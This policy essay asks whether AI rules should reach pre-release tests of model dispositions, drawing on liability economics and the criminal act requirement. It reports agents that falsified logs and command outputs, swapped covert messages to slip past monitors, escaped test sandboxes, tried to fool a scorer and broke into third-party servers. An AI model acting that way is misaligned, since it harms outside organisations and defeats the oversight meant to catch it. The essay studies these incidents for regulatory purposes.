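# Should AI rules cover only what deployed models do, or also tests of their dispositions before release?

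## The choice a rule-maker faces

A law on artificial intelligence can apply after a model in use does something wrong. It can also require the company that built the model to test it before release. Such tests look for abilities, such as whether the model could break into a computer network, or for tendencies, such as whether it deceives the people who operate it or goes beyond its instructions when it gets the chance. The dispute is mostly about whether a legislature should require tests for tendencies at all, and whether a bad result should have any legal effect before the model has harmed anyone.

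The models in question are general-purpose, meaning they write text, produce code and operate software instead of doing one fixed job. The companies that train the most capable ones are called frontier developers, and laws usually identify these companies by computing power, revenue or spending.

### From training data to daily use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides the making of such a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean large amounts of text, images and other material. In pre-training, they feed this material to a neural network for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections (its weights) until it has learned broad patterns. Post-training then shapes how the model responds, partly by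 rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The developer next builds the model into a system that people can use, deploys it, and then monitors and updates it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. A model becomes an AI agent when further software lets it plan, use tools and act on a computer with little supervision.

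Developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the results satisfy them, and they often keep training a model after release. "Before release" therefore covers months in which the model keeps changing, and the version that passed a test in March may differ from the one customers use in June.

A regulator can apply rules to an algorithm at three stages. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) illustrates them with a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. Before training, the regulator can forbid the bank to use certain data, such as borrowers' protected characteristics. After training but before deployment, the regulator can test the algorithm in a simulated downturn and decide whether the bank may use it. After deployment, the regulator can examine the loans the bank made and penalise unfair disparities.

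Their model shows how a check on the trained algorithm differs from a check on its results. The bank chooses a policy *f*, and then some state of the world *θ* occurs, including who applies and how well the economy does. A rule on the trained algorithm restricts *f* itself, while a rule on results restricts only the outcome of running *f* in state *θ*, and the bank does not control *θ*. Regulators who look only at results therefore risk punishing a lender for bad luck, and they may miss a reckless one whose borrowers happened to repay. But checking results is cheaper, because loan outcomes are easy to count, while examining a complicated algorithm takes data, staff and expertise. A regulator short of money can end up choosing to check results for that reason alone.

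Gillis and her co-authors point out that human decision-making has no such middle point. Nobody can fully write down how a loan officer will decide before he decides, whereas a trained algorithm is complete before anyone relies on it. This advantage shrinks with general-purpose models. A credit algorithm takes a fixed list of inputs, but an agent can be given any instruction in any setting, so testers can only sample its behaviour.

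A rule can also apply at one time and be checked at another. A law might require tests before release but have the regulator review the records only after an accident. A legislature can also regulate at more than one point, as New York's RAISE Act does from January 2027. According to the National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*, developers must publish a report on a new frontier model before or at deployment and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, and the largest developers must also submit regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

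### Capability and disposition

Roughly, a model has the capability to do X if it would usually succeed when it tried to do X (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*). A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions have yet occurred. Technical papers mostly say "propensity", which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) recommends as less loaded than "alignment", the usual term for how well a system's goals fit human values. A dispositional evaluation measures how often a model behaves in a given way when it has the chance and nobody has told it to.

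Any competent bookkeeper with the password to her firm's ledger has the capability to change an entry after the books have closed. Whether she does so in a bad month, with the auditor away, depends on her disposition, which an accountancy exam would not measure.

One model can be more capable of harmful behavior than another but less disposed to it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is much better at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI also gave both models simulated hacking tasks so hard that cheating was tempting, and placed bait in the surrounding security infrastructure. Sol went for the bait in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These are the developer's own figures, from tests without the safeguards that surround the models in normal use.

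Capabilities and dispositions need to be measured differently. In the standard statistical model of test-taking, more of a capability always raises the chance of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that too much or too little of a disposition can often lower it. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the middle option is best, but a reckless chooser would take the last and a timid one the first. They therefore model the chance of success as the product of two S-shaped curves, one that rises at the lower edge of an ideal range and one that falls at its upper edge. In their experiments, measures of capability and disposition together predicted performance better than either did alone.

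A legislator can regulate capabilities by setting a threshold and attaching duties to any model above it. Some dispositions need an acceptable range instead, because an agent that asks permission at every step is useless and one that never asks is dangerous. For other dispositions, such as a tendency to falsify records, the right level is zero.

Capability tests show what harm is possible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that evaluators must also assess a system's propensity to use its capabilities to judge how likely that harm is. It adds that methods for measuring capability and propensity are still immature, and that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful behaviour.

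### The log-editing agent

In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a coding agent. The system logs every action the agent takes so that people can check what it did, and the agent's instructions forbid it to alter the log. The company tests the agent in 200 simulated runs before release, and in 3 of them (1.5%) it edits the log anyway. No users have been harmed, because the agent has not been released. The company plans to release it next month.

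People describe findings like the company's in loose terms, such as "the AI covers its tracks," that can refer to any of five things.

| What the claim may refer to | In the case of the log-editing agent | Who can come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| An internal state | Something in the model's weights or processing that leads to the edits | Nobody |
| A disposition | A tendency to edit the log under certain conditions | Nobody yet |
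| An act in a simulated test | The edits in 3 of 200 runs | Nobody, while the simulation stays sealed |
| An act on real systems during a test | An edit to the log of a real server that the agent reached from the test | The owner of the server, who may have no part in the test |
| An act in deployment | An edit made while working for a customer or for the developer's own engineers | Whoever relies on the log |

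The company has observed three acts in a simulation and infers a disposition from them. That inference can be wrong if the runs were unlike real work or if the agent behaved differently because it recognised a test. The agent's internal state is a step further removed from the observed acts. Researchers can try to study it directly, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that nobody yet understands how these models work internally well enough for a rigorous safety assessment, and that practically all useful assessments look at behaviour.

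People misunderstand each other when they are arguing about different rows of the table. One person may object to penalising a machine's "thoughts", meaning its internal states, while another replies that the machine "has already done it", meaning an act. The second person should specify whether the act happened in a simulation, on a third party's server or in a customer's office.

### Between the laboratory and the market

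A legislator might hope to avoid these distinctions by asking only whether the company has deployed the model. Two common situations defeat that plan.

One is internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. External deployment makes a model available to customers or the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, also distinguish internal deployment from development, because an internally deployed model is already doing work and producing value. If the company's engineers started using the log-editing agent on their own code this week, it would be in real use a month before its release, and an edited log would hide actions it had taken on that code.

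Internal use can also be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper describe companies that internally run "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. These companies also let internal systems read proprietary code, write experimental code or launch the training of other models. A public chatbot has no such permissions. Outsiders see little of this because internal use produces no customer complaints or press reviews. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about it. Stix and colleagues expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them.

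Some companies already test models before using them internally. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra-class models must pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use them. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, calls for safeguards on risky internal uses as well as public releases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the EU's AI Act can already apply to models a company never releases.

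The other situation is a test that affects the real world. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) explains how this happens. When ordinary software fails a test, a programmer fixes it before the next round. An agent that fails can make a new plan, try another tool or write one, and look for a route that nobody foresaw. If the task is impossible inside the simulation, an internet connection becomes useful to the agent. Evaluators may also have switched off some safeguards to see the behaviour those safeguards normally suppress. The test can then harm an organisation that did not train, test or host the model, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents compromised a third party's systems during a cyber evaluation.

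Lu's remedy is to add a second, outer boundary that stays closed whatever the agent does, while evaluators may relax controls inside the test area. If an agent breaks out of the inner area but stops at the outer boundary, its testers learn something valuable and may let it continue for a while to see what it does next. In deployment, the operator should stop the same behaviour at once. An agent that gets through both boundaries has acted on real systems even though no one has deployed it, so a rule that covers only conduct in deployment would not apply.

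### Three possible rules

With these distinctions in hand, a legislator who learns of the log-editing agent has three broad answers to choose from.

A legislator can write rules that apply only after an AI system causes harm. The company would then release the agent next month as planned, and legal consequences would follow only if the agent altered a log in real use and somebody suffered as a result. Courts and regulators would be dealing with an event that had happened, and no company would lose a product because of a misleading test. The drawback is that somebody must be harmed before there is evidence to act on. The legislator must also decide whether "real use" includes use in the developer's own offices, and what to do about tests that go wrong.

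The law can require only tests of capabilities. The company would have to find out whether its agent can, when pushed, break into protected networks or help someone make a weapon, and a dangerous result would create further duties. The three edited logs would hardly count, because almost any agent with permission to write files can edit a log. A capability test would show an ability that competing agents share, and the company would not have to tell anyone how often its agent edits logs without being asked.

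Or the law can require tests of dispositions as well. The company would then legally have to do the 200 runs and deal with the three edits before anyone depends on the agent. This means applying the law to a forecast, based on a sample, of conduct that may never occur outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the general difficulty as an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive proof may leave people exposed. A duty to test also leaves open what the company must do about the three runs. It might have to report them to a regulator, retrain the agent, remove its permission to write to the log, or delay the release.

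## Whether it is enough to wait for deployed conduct

People who want the law to act only after harm occurs usually still want it to treat that harm seriously. They want courts and agencies to pursue fraud, discrimination and carelessness whether or not the offender used AI, and they want legislatures not to regulate how models are built.

### The case for waiting

How dangerous a model is depends heavily on where and how people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, illustrate this with phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harm is on the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Disinformation is similar, because a propagandist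 can ask a model for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in the scanners that email providers already run.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mostly about people misusing models, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The log-editing agent is one of these harder cases. Its instructions forbid the edit and it makes the edit anyway, so nobody has hidden the context from it. A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, takes the sensible middle view that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep testing before release but want outsiders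 to lead it, because a developer that learns its model can help hackers, and cannot fix this, would have been better off not knowing.

Another argument is that liability leaves developers free to experiment. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has pressed this argument on American legislators. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer, since the law punishes people who hurt someone with a hammer but doesn't dictate how hammers are made. Lawmakers also put no duties on the engineers who designed the protocols behind email and the web. Perault adds that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers to complicated rules, while a startup cannot.

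a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* fills in the details. It points out that most American law works after the fact, and it likens preventive duties to "Minority Report-style" policing, after the film in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. Courts would presume that the user is liable for what he prompts a model to produce, unless the developer was clearly at fault. Legislatures would consider capping damages and barring claims that come too long after a product's release. A developer that promptly reported a failure to a federal agency would receive some legal protection for the report. The firm has money in companies that stricter rules would burden, although it argues that its funds, which run for 10 to 20 years, would also suffer if unsafe products turned the public against AI.

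This scheme works best when a person asks for something unlawful and gets it. It works poorly for the log-editing agent, because the customer asks for working code and never asks the agent to edit the logs.

Defenders of waiting also doubt that regulators know enough to write good tests. According to a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to become obsolete. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives a good example. A California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, at about the same time that OpenAI released o1, a model that improves when it has more time to reason. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's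 threshold. A test for a disposition could become obsolete just as quickly. If a statute prescribed 200 runs with a single agent, regulators might learn little from the results about what hundreds of agents do together.

Engler (2022) raised similar doubts before ChatGPT existed, when the EU was drafting its AI Act. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, he objected that no check on a general-purpose model could guarantee that it would work well in every later application. He wanted developers to hand the model over to any company that used it for a high-risk purpose such as hiring. That company could then test the model in its finished product and take full responsibility. His version of use-based regulation therefore still includes testing before use, done by the company that knows how the model will be used.

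### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation mainly on the characteristics of the company, rather than on its models or how they are used. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer can do little to make it more dangerous, so regulators can sensibly approve drugs one at a time. A bank's product can become risky overnight because a procedure failed elsewhere in the bank, so much financial regulation applies to the institution as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. Developers keep modifying their models, combine them with other software and use them internally, and an employee could steal a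 valuable algorithm without touching a model.

They have two complaints about use-based rules. First, a tendency to deceive arises in training, and customers can do little to detect it. A rule addressed to customers makes no sense if the danger is that the model will defraud them. Second, rules on use can burden far more people than rules on developers. Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required paperwork for any AI system with a material effect on decisions such as hiring. By their reading, a business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement.

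They also warn against a law that applies only to models with dangerous properties, since developers would then have a reason not to look for them. Under their scheme, a covered company might instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous new propensities it had found in the models it was training, storing or deploying. The law would not need to define a "new model" or a "release".

This approach determines which companies the law covers, but not what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from simple disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants, and they decline to choose. A legislature could adopt their trigger and require many tests of dispositions or none. The trigger would also miss some developers, such as the company with the log-editing agent if it spent $100 million a year on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very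 good answer to serious risks from developers behind the frontier.

### When the threat of a lawsuit works

Economists of law have long asked whether the fear of paying damages makes companies careful enough. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares a system in which victims sue after an accident with one in which a regulator sets requirements beforehand. In either system, the aim is for a company to take a precaution when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Shavell identifies four conditions that determine which system does better:

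- Who knows more about the risk. If the company understands its activity better than the regulator does, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company.
- Whether the company could pay for all the harm. If it could not, part of the harm costs it nothing and it will take too little care.
- Whether the company would actually face a lawsuit. Victims may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to bother suing.
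- What it costs to run the system. Courts spend money mainly when harm has occurred, whereas a regulator spends money on careful and careless companies alike.

Shavell thinks the first and last conditions generally favour liability and the middle two favour regulation, so that a sensible legal system often uses both.

A numerical example illustrates the second condition. Suppose a firm's agent has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and the firm could remove that risk by spending $50 million on tests and repairs. The expected harm is $100 million, so the precaution is worth twice its price. But the firm is worth only $2 billion. If the harm occurs, the firm will pay that much and go bankrupt, so its expected liability is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. The firm therefore saves $30 million on average by skipping the precaution.

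Let *p* be the chance of harm, *H* the size of the harm, *W* the most the firm can pay, and *q* the chance that the victims sue and win if harm occurs. A precaution that costs *c* and removes the risk is worth taking if *c* < *pH*. The firm has a financial reason to take it only if *c* < *p* × *q* × min(*H*, *W*), where min(*H*, *W*) is the smaller of *H* and *W*. In the example, even if the victims were certain to sue and win, the threat of a lawsuit would change the firm's decision only if the firm were worth more than $5 billion. If the victims had only a 40% chance, a firm of any size would expect to pay at most $40 million and would skip the precaution.

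A cap on damages has the same effect as a small *W*. If the law limited the firm's liability to $1 billion, as a16z's idea of caps might, expected liability would fall to $10 million however rich the firm was. A legislature could do the opposite by requiring developers to carry insurance. Insurers would then have their own reason to ask for test results before setting premiums.

Shavell's first condition seems to give only limited support for waiting. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does. The company with the log-editing agent, for example, knows about three bad runs that the regulator doesn't know about. But a company gains that knowledge by testing, and one that expects to pay little for harm has little reason to pay for tests. The cost of regulation also looks like less of an obstacle here than in most industries. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten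 American companies at the frontier, so a duty on them would involve far fewer inspections than a duty on everyone who uses AI.

The agent's fault also affects *q*, because liability relies on evidence after the event and this agent sometimes alters that evidence. If it damages a customer's code and then edits the log, the customer may never learn what happened.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

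On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said that its models had done it. The details come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August.

OpenAI's agents were taking a capability test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to obtain a secret string. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses for its public products. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but could use an internal service called Artifactory to install software. By 8 July some agents had found that they could leave one another messages there, encoded in folder names. They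 also exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. On 10 July one agent collected 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face login keys and shared them with the rest. Over the following days the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

OpenAI investigated with advice from the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited in METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI risk. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to derive the flags without solving the tasks. They then worried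 that the automatic scorer would detect this, and the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI found that its version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

Some agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. Greenblatt counts more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those examined, in which an agent deliberately made a command appear to return a false result. The attempts the investigators saw were crude trials, and the agents never managed to alter the original transcripts. Greenblatt adds that the agents mostly seemed to be trying to fool the scorer rather than people. A falsified record would be unreliable as evidence in either case.

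A rule limited to released products would not have covered any of this. The activity came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it, and that model was being tested rather than used by a customer. A rule that also covered internal deployment might not have applied either, since a test is not yet internal use.

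OpenAI had warnings before the attack, although no formal test result predicted it. An agent left the first note in Artifactory on 12 May, during training, and another agent reached the internet on 26 May. One OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. When agents overloaded Artifactory in early July, the staff who responded did not realise that agents had been using it to communicate. They fixed some flaws, accidentally wiped the message board and let the tests resume. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe its infrastructure and to exchange unauthorised messages had both become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on them.

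Hindsight makes these behaviours look easier to detect than they were, since OpenAI tuned its monitoring software to look for them after it knew about them. It built a test for a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure only after the incident. Even so, the tendency had left traces for two months before it harmed an outsider.

The timing is also a problem for advocates of pre-release testing, because a law that required dispositional tests before public release would never have applied to a model that OpenAI planned to keep internal. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* makes the broader point that a dangerous model already exists inside the company by the time anyone tests it for release, and thieves could steal it. If a legislature wants tests to prevent incidents like this one, it has to require them during training or before risky internal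 work.

### Three intrusions that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during six runs, the earliest in April. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor, Irregular.

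| Model | How it reached real systems | What it did as signs grew that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs it attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and obtained access to several hundred rows of data | Recognised each time that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour | Reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided it was still in a simulation |
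| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

A rule on released products would have missed all three incidents, even though two of the models have names that customers know. Anthropic mentions no earlier test that showed how these models would react when they encountered a real system. The incidents became such a test by accident, since all three models had an open connection and false instructions, and they reacted differently. Anthropic warns against reading much into the differences, because the scenarios also differed and nobody had designed them for comparison. A proper dispositional evaluation would run each model many times through the same sealed scenario, with the same gradual clues that its target was real.

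These incidents are also evidence about Shavell's third condition. When Anthropic published its account, it had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so they could hardly have sued over it. The threat of liability would have depended on Anthropic searching its own files and disclosing what it found. This is a reason to take seriously a16z's suggestion to legally protect developers that report their failures, although such protection also reduces what a careless developer expects to pay.

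Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, according to Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*.

### Who answers for what an agent does

Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. Slabe writes that by late August the company had not sued and had instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. He thinks this was rational for a smaller company that depends on the wider AI industry. Outsiders cannot tell whether Hugging Face recovered its losses privately.

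A human who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes, but no court can convict an AI agent, because it is not a legal person. Convicting its developer is also difficult. American law can hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of his job and for the company's benefit. English law can do so when a senior manager commits the crime while acting within his authority. In both countries the prosecutor generally needs to prove that a human had a guilty mind, and Slabe sees no offence that clearly fits the July attack.

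Lawyers have proposed several changes to liability law. Gabriel Weil would make frontier developers strictly liable in civil law, as keepers of wild animals are, so a victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Mihailis Diamantis would have criminal courts treat a company's AI like an employee if the company controls the AI and benefits from what it does. Slabe objects that this would ignore the quality of the company's safeguards, and that courts would still have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour.

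Slabe proposes a new offence, modelled on a British law that makes large organisations guilty if they fail to prevent fraud committed for their benefit. A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed the system and deployed it, even if only internally. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

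These proposals change different parts of the inequality. Strict liability raises *q* because victims have less to prove, but it doesn't help when the firm cannot pay or the victim never notices the harm. Slabe's offence would let the state act when the victim prefers not to, and a court could order a convicted company to withdraw a model or reform its procedures. The offence would still require harm first, but his defence of reasonable precautions would give developers a reason to test earlier. If the log-editing agent later caused serious damage, the company would have to explain in court why it had released the agent after seeing three edited logs. A company that had never run the tests would have to explain why it hadn't, but unless courts treated the omission as unreasonable, companies would be safer not testing.

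### Were these failures of containment?

Defenders of conduct rules can answer that the incidents of 2026 resulted mostly from badly sealed test environments. Anthropic describes its own cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. On this view, a legislature should require developers to check their test environments for open connections, monitor tests as they run, stop them when something looks wrong and tell anyone who is harmed. A court could judge whether a developer had done these things without forming an opinion about what the model is disposed to do.

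OpenAI's findings support this reply. It already used software to monitor models' written reasoning during much of its training and internal coding, but not during these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Outside investigators have not confirmed these claims, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

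A containment rule of this kind would be an improvement on waiting for released products to cause harm, but adopting it means abandoning much of the case for waiting, because it regulates how companies develop and test models, which Perault does not want the law to do. He could respond that a company running a hacking test is itself using AI, and that ordinary negligence law already covers careless users. That may well be right, but the victims would still have to discover the intrusion and decide to sue.

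The reply works better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic's models went through a connection that should have been closed. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, the sealed environment where the agents worked, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI itself counts the models' behaviour among the causes, including their persistence with impossible tasks and their willingness to adopt other agents' goals. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Other agents read the same board, judged the activity unethical and left.

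How strong containment must be therefore depends partly on the model inside it. A sandbox adequate for a model that gives up when first blocked may not hold one that spends days looking for another way out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants investigators to ask after such incidents. One is whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is a question about its disposition.

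A legislature could avoid that question by making developers contain every capable model as if it would try to escape. This rule would be simple to state and perhaps wise for hacking tests, though expensive. It cannot be enough for a released agent, because customers want agents that can reach the internet, change files and run programs. The company with the log-editing agent could store its log where the agent cannot write, and a careful engineer might do so without any test. But the agent would still have access to the customer's code, and a secure log would only record what it did there.

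## Whether the criminal law's act requirement stands in the way

When a16z compares preventive duties on AI developers to arrests for future murders, it appeals to an old principle of criminal law called the act requirement. Courts do not punish people for a thought, an intention or a bad character unless they also acted, or failed to act where the law required it. If this requirement applied to AI models, a legislature could not penalize a tendency that had appeared only in tests. People who want rules to cover only what deployed models do would then have an argument that didn't depend on what regulation costs or how much regulators know.

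### Where the principle comes from

The Roman jurist Ulpian wrote that nobody suffers punishment for a thought, and the emperor Justinian's lawyers included the line in the Digest, their sixth-century compilation of Roman law. In *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), Mendlow traces one practical reason for the rule to the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone. Blackstone thought a fixed plan to commit a crime was almost as wicked as the crime, but he wrote that "no temporal tribunal can search the heart", and that a court cannot punish what it cannot know.

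The Model Penal Code, which American scholars published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, contains a modern version of the act requirement. Under section 2.01, a person can be guilty of an offence only through "conduct that includes a voluntary act" or a failure to do something he was physically able to do.

In the same year, the Supreme Court wrote part of the principle into constitutional law. California had made it a crime to be addicted to narcotics, so an addict could go to jail without ever having used a drug in the state. In *Robinson v. California*, the Court held that punishing someone for this status, which it likened to an illness, was cruel and unusual.

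The Court has refused to extend the rule since. *Powell v. Texas* (1968) concerned an alcoholic whom a Texas court had fined for being drunk in public. Five of the nine justices upheld his conviction, and four of them reasoned that Texas had punished him for being in public while drunk on a particular occasion, not for being an alcoholic. In *Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), homeless people argued that an Oregon city was punishing them for being homeless when it fined them for camping on public land. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the city had banned an act, whether the person camping was homeless or a backpacker on holiday. The majority doubted that *Robinson* fitted the text of the Eighth Amendment, but saw no need to reconsider it.

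*Robinson* therefore still forbids states from convicting someone merely for what he is, but it does little else. Husak (2007), in *Rethinking the Act Requirement*, observes that courts almost never strike down a statute for failing to require an act, and that scholars developed the principle more than judges did. An AI company would be unlikely to defeat a testing law in court by citing the act requirement. The more serious question is whether the reasons behind the requirement also count against such a law.

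### How near to thought the law already goes

Courts already convict people who have harmed nobody. Under section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code, a person is guilty of an attempt if he takes a "substantial step" towards a crime he intends to commit and the step strongly confirms his intention. Studying the layout of a house may be enough if he intends to burgle it, but it is not an attempt if he has no criminal intention. The Code gives a would-be burglar a defence if he voluntarily and completely abandons the plan.

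Conspirators can be guilty even earlier, because their offence is agreeing to commit a crime. For the most serious crimes, the Code does not require proof that any of them then acted on the agreement.

Intentions also matter once a crime is under way. A federal carjacking law that Mendlow discusses applies only if the thief intends to kill or seriously hurt someone. One thief planned to hurt nobody but would have used his gun if a driver had resisted. The Supreme Court held in 1999 that this conditional intention was enough, and the evidence for it seems to have come entirely from his accomplice. Mendlow (2020), in *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes*, later argued that the criminal law may in a sense punish thought regularly. He thinks courts should always punish the criminal action and never punish the accompanying state of mind as a separate wrong. This would change how they punish attempts,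 hate crimes and terrorism.

Possession is the oddest case, because having a thing is not an act in any ordinary sense. Yet New York alone has more than 150 possession offences, according to a count Husak cites, covering objects from toy guns to graffiti tools. The Model Penal Code treats possession as an act if the possessor knowingly obtained the thing, or knew he had it for long enough to get rid of it. Husak calls this nonsense if taken literally, because a man who owns socks is not continuously performing an act of owning them.

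### Husak's alternative

Husak thinks the law should ask whether a person had control over what happened. He compares this principle with the act requirement by looking for cases where the two lead to different results. In an example from the philosopher Antony Duff, a man is standing beside a valuable vase when a child takes hold of his arm and swings it towards the vase. The man could easily resist but lets it happen. Whether he "acted" is unclear, but Husak thinks this hardly matters, because the man could have saved the vase. If somebody had instead shoved him into it too hard for him to resist, he would not be to blame, even though his body did the damage.

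Control also explains why a court may convict a driver who kills pedestrians during an epileptic seizure. He could not steer during the seizure, but if he knew he was prone to seizures, he could have chosen not to drive.

Husak admits that he cannot define control precisely or say how much is enough. *Intoxication and the Act/Control/Agency Requirement* (2012) accepts his criticism of the act requirement but rejects control as a replacement, because courts in several countries convict extremely drunk offenders who had lost control of their actions. *Action and Agency in the Criminal Law* (2009) treats the act requirement as a rough generalisation and prefers a condition of "practical agency". Others, including Child in *Defence of a basic voluntary act requirement in criminal law* (2020), want to keep a basic version of the act requirement.

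The choice between these theories matters less for AI developers than one might expect. Training a model and releasing it are both acts, and until release the developer has extensive control over the model. It can retrain the model, restrict it or decide not to release it. However, Husak's principle would protect a developer from punishment for a tendency that no reasonable test could have found.

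### Three practical reasons, and whether they apply to AI

Blackstone's reason for the act requirement was that intentions are hard to prove. Mendlow replies that people rely on one another's stated intentions every day, for example when a friend promises to come to lunch. He borrows a case from the legal scholar Glanville Williams in which a man strikes a match beside a haystack. The act alone doesn't show whether the man meant to burn the hay or light his pipe, but if he later confesses that he meant to burn it, and the court believes him, the confession proves his intention. Mendlow concedes that such proof is usually difficult and that relying on confessions invites abuse.

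A model's tendencies are in one respect easier to establish than a man's. Testers can put an agent in the same situation 200 times with no memory of the earlier runs, which nobody can do with the man beside the haystack. They may still misread the results. A court judging the developer has a simpler job, since ordinary records can show whether the company ran the tests and what it did next. The court doesn't have to examine users' minds, and testers who use invented tasks don't have to read users' conversations.

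A second reason not to punish thoughts is that people may change their minds. Duff argues that the state should treat someone planning a crime as a responsible person who can still be persuaded to stop. Police may warn him or reason with him, but punishing him for the plan would treat him as though he could not be persuaded. Mendlow replies that if the evidence leaves no doubt that a man will go ahead, continuing to give him the benefit of the doubt is naive rather than respectful. He adds that Duff needs to prove that forming the plan is not already a punishable wrong, but only assumes it.

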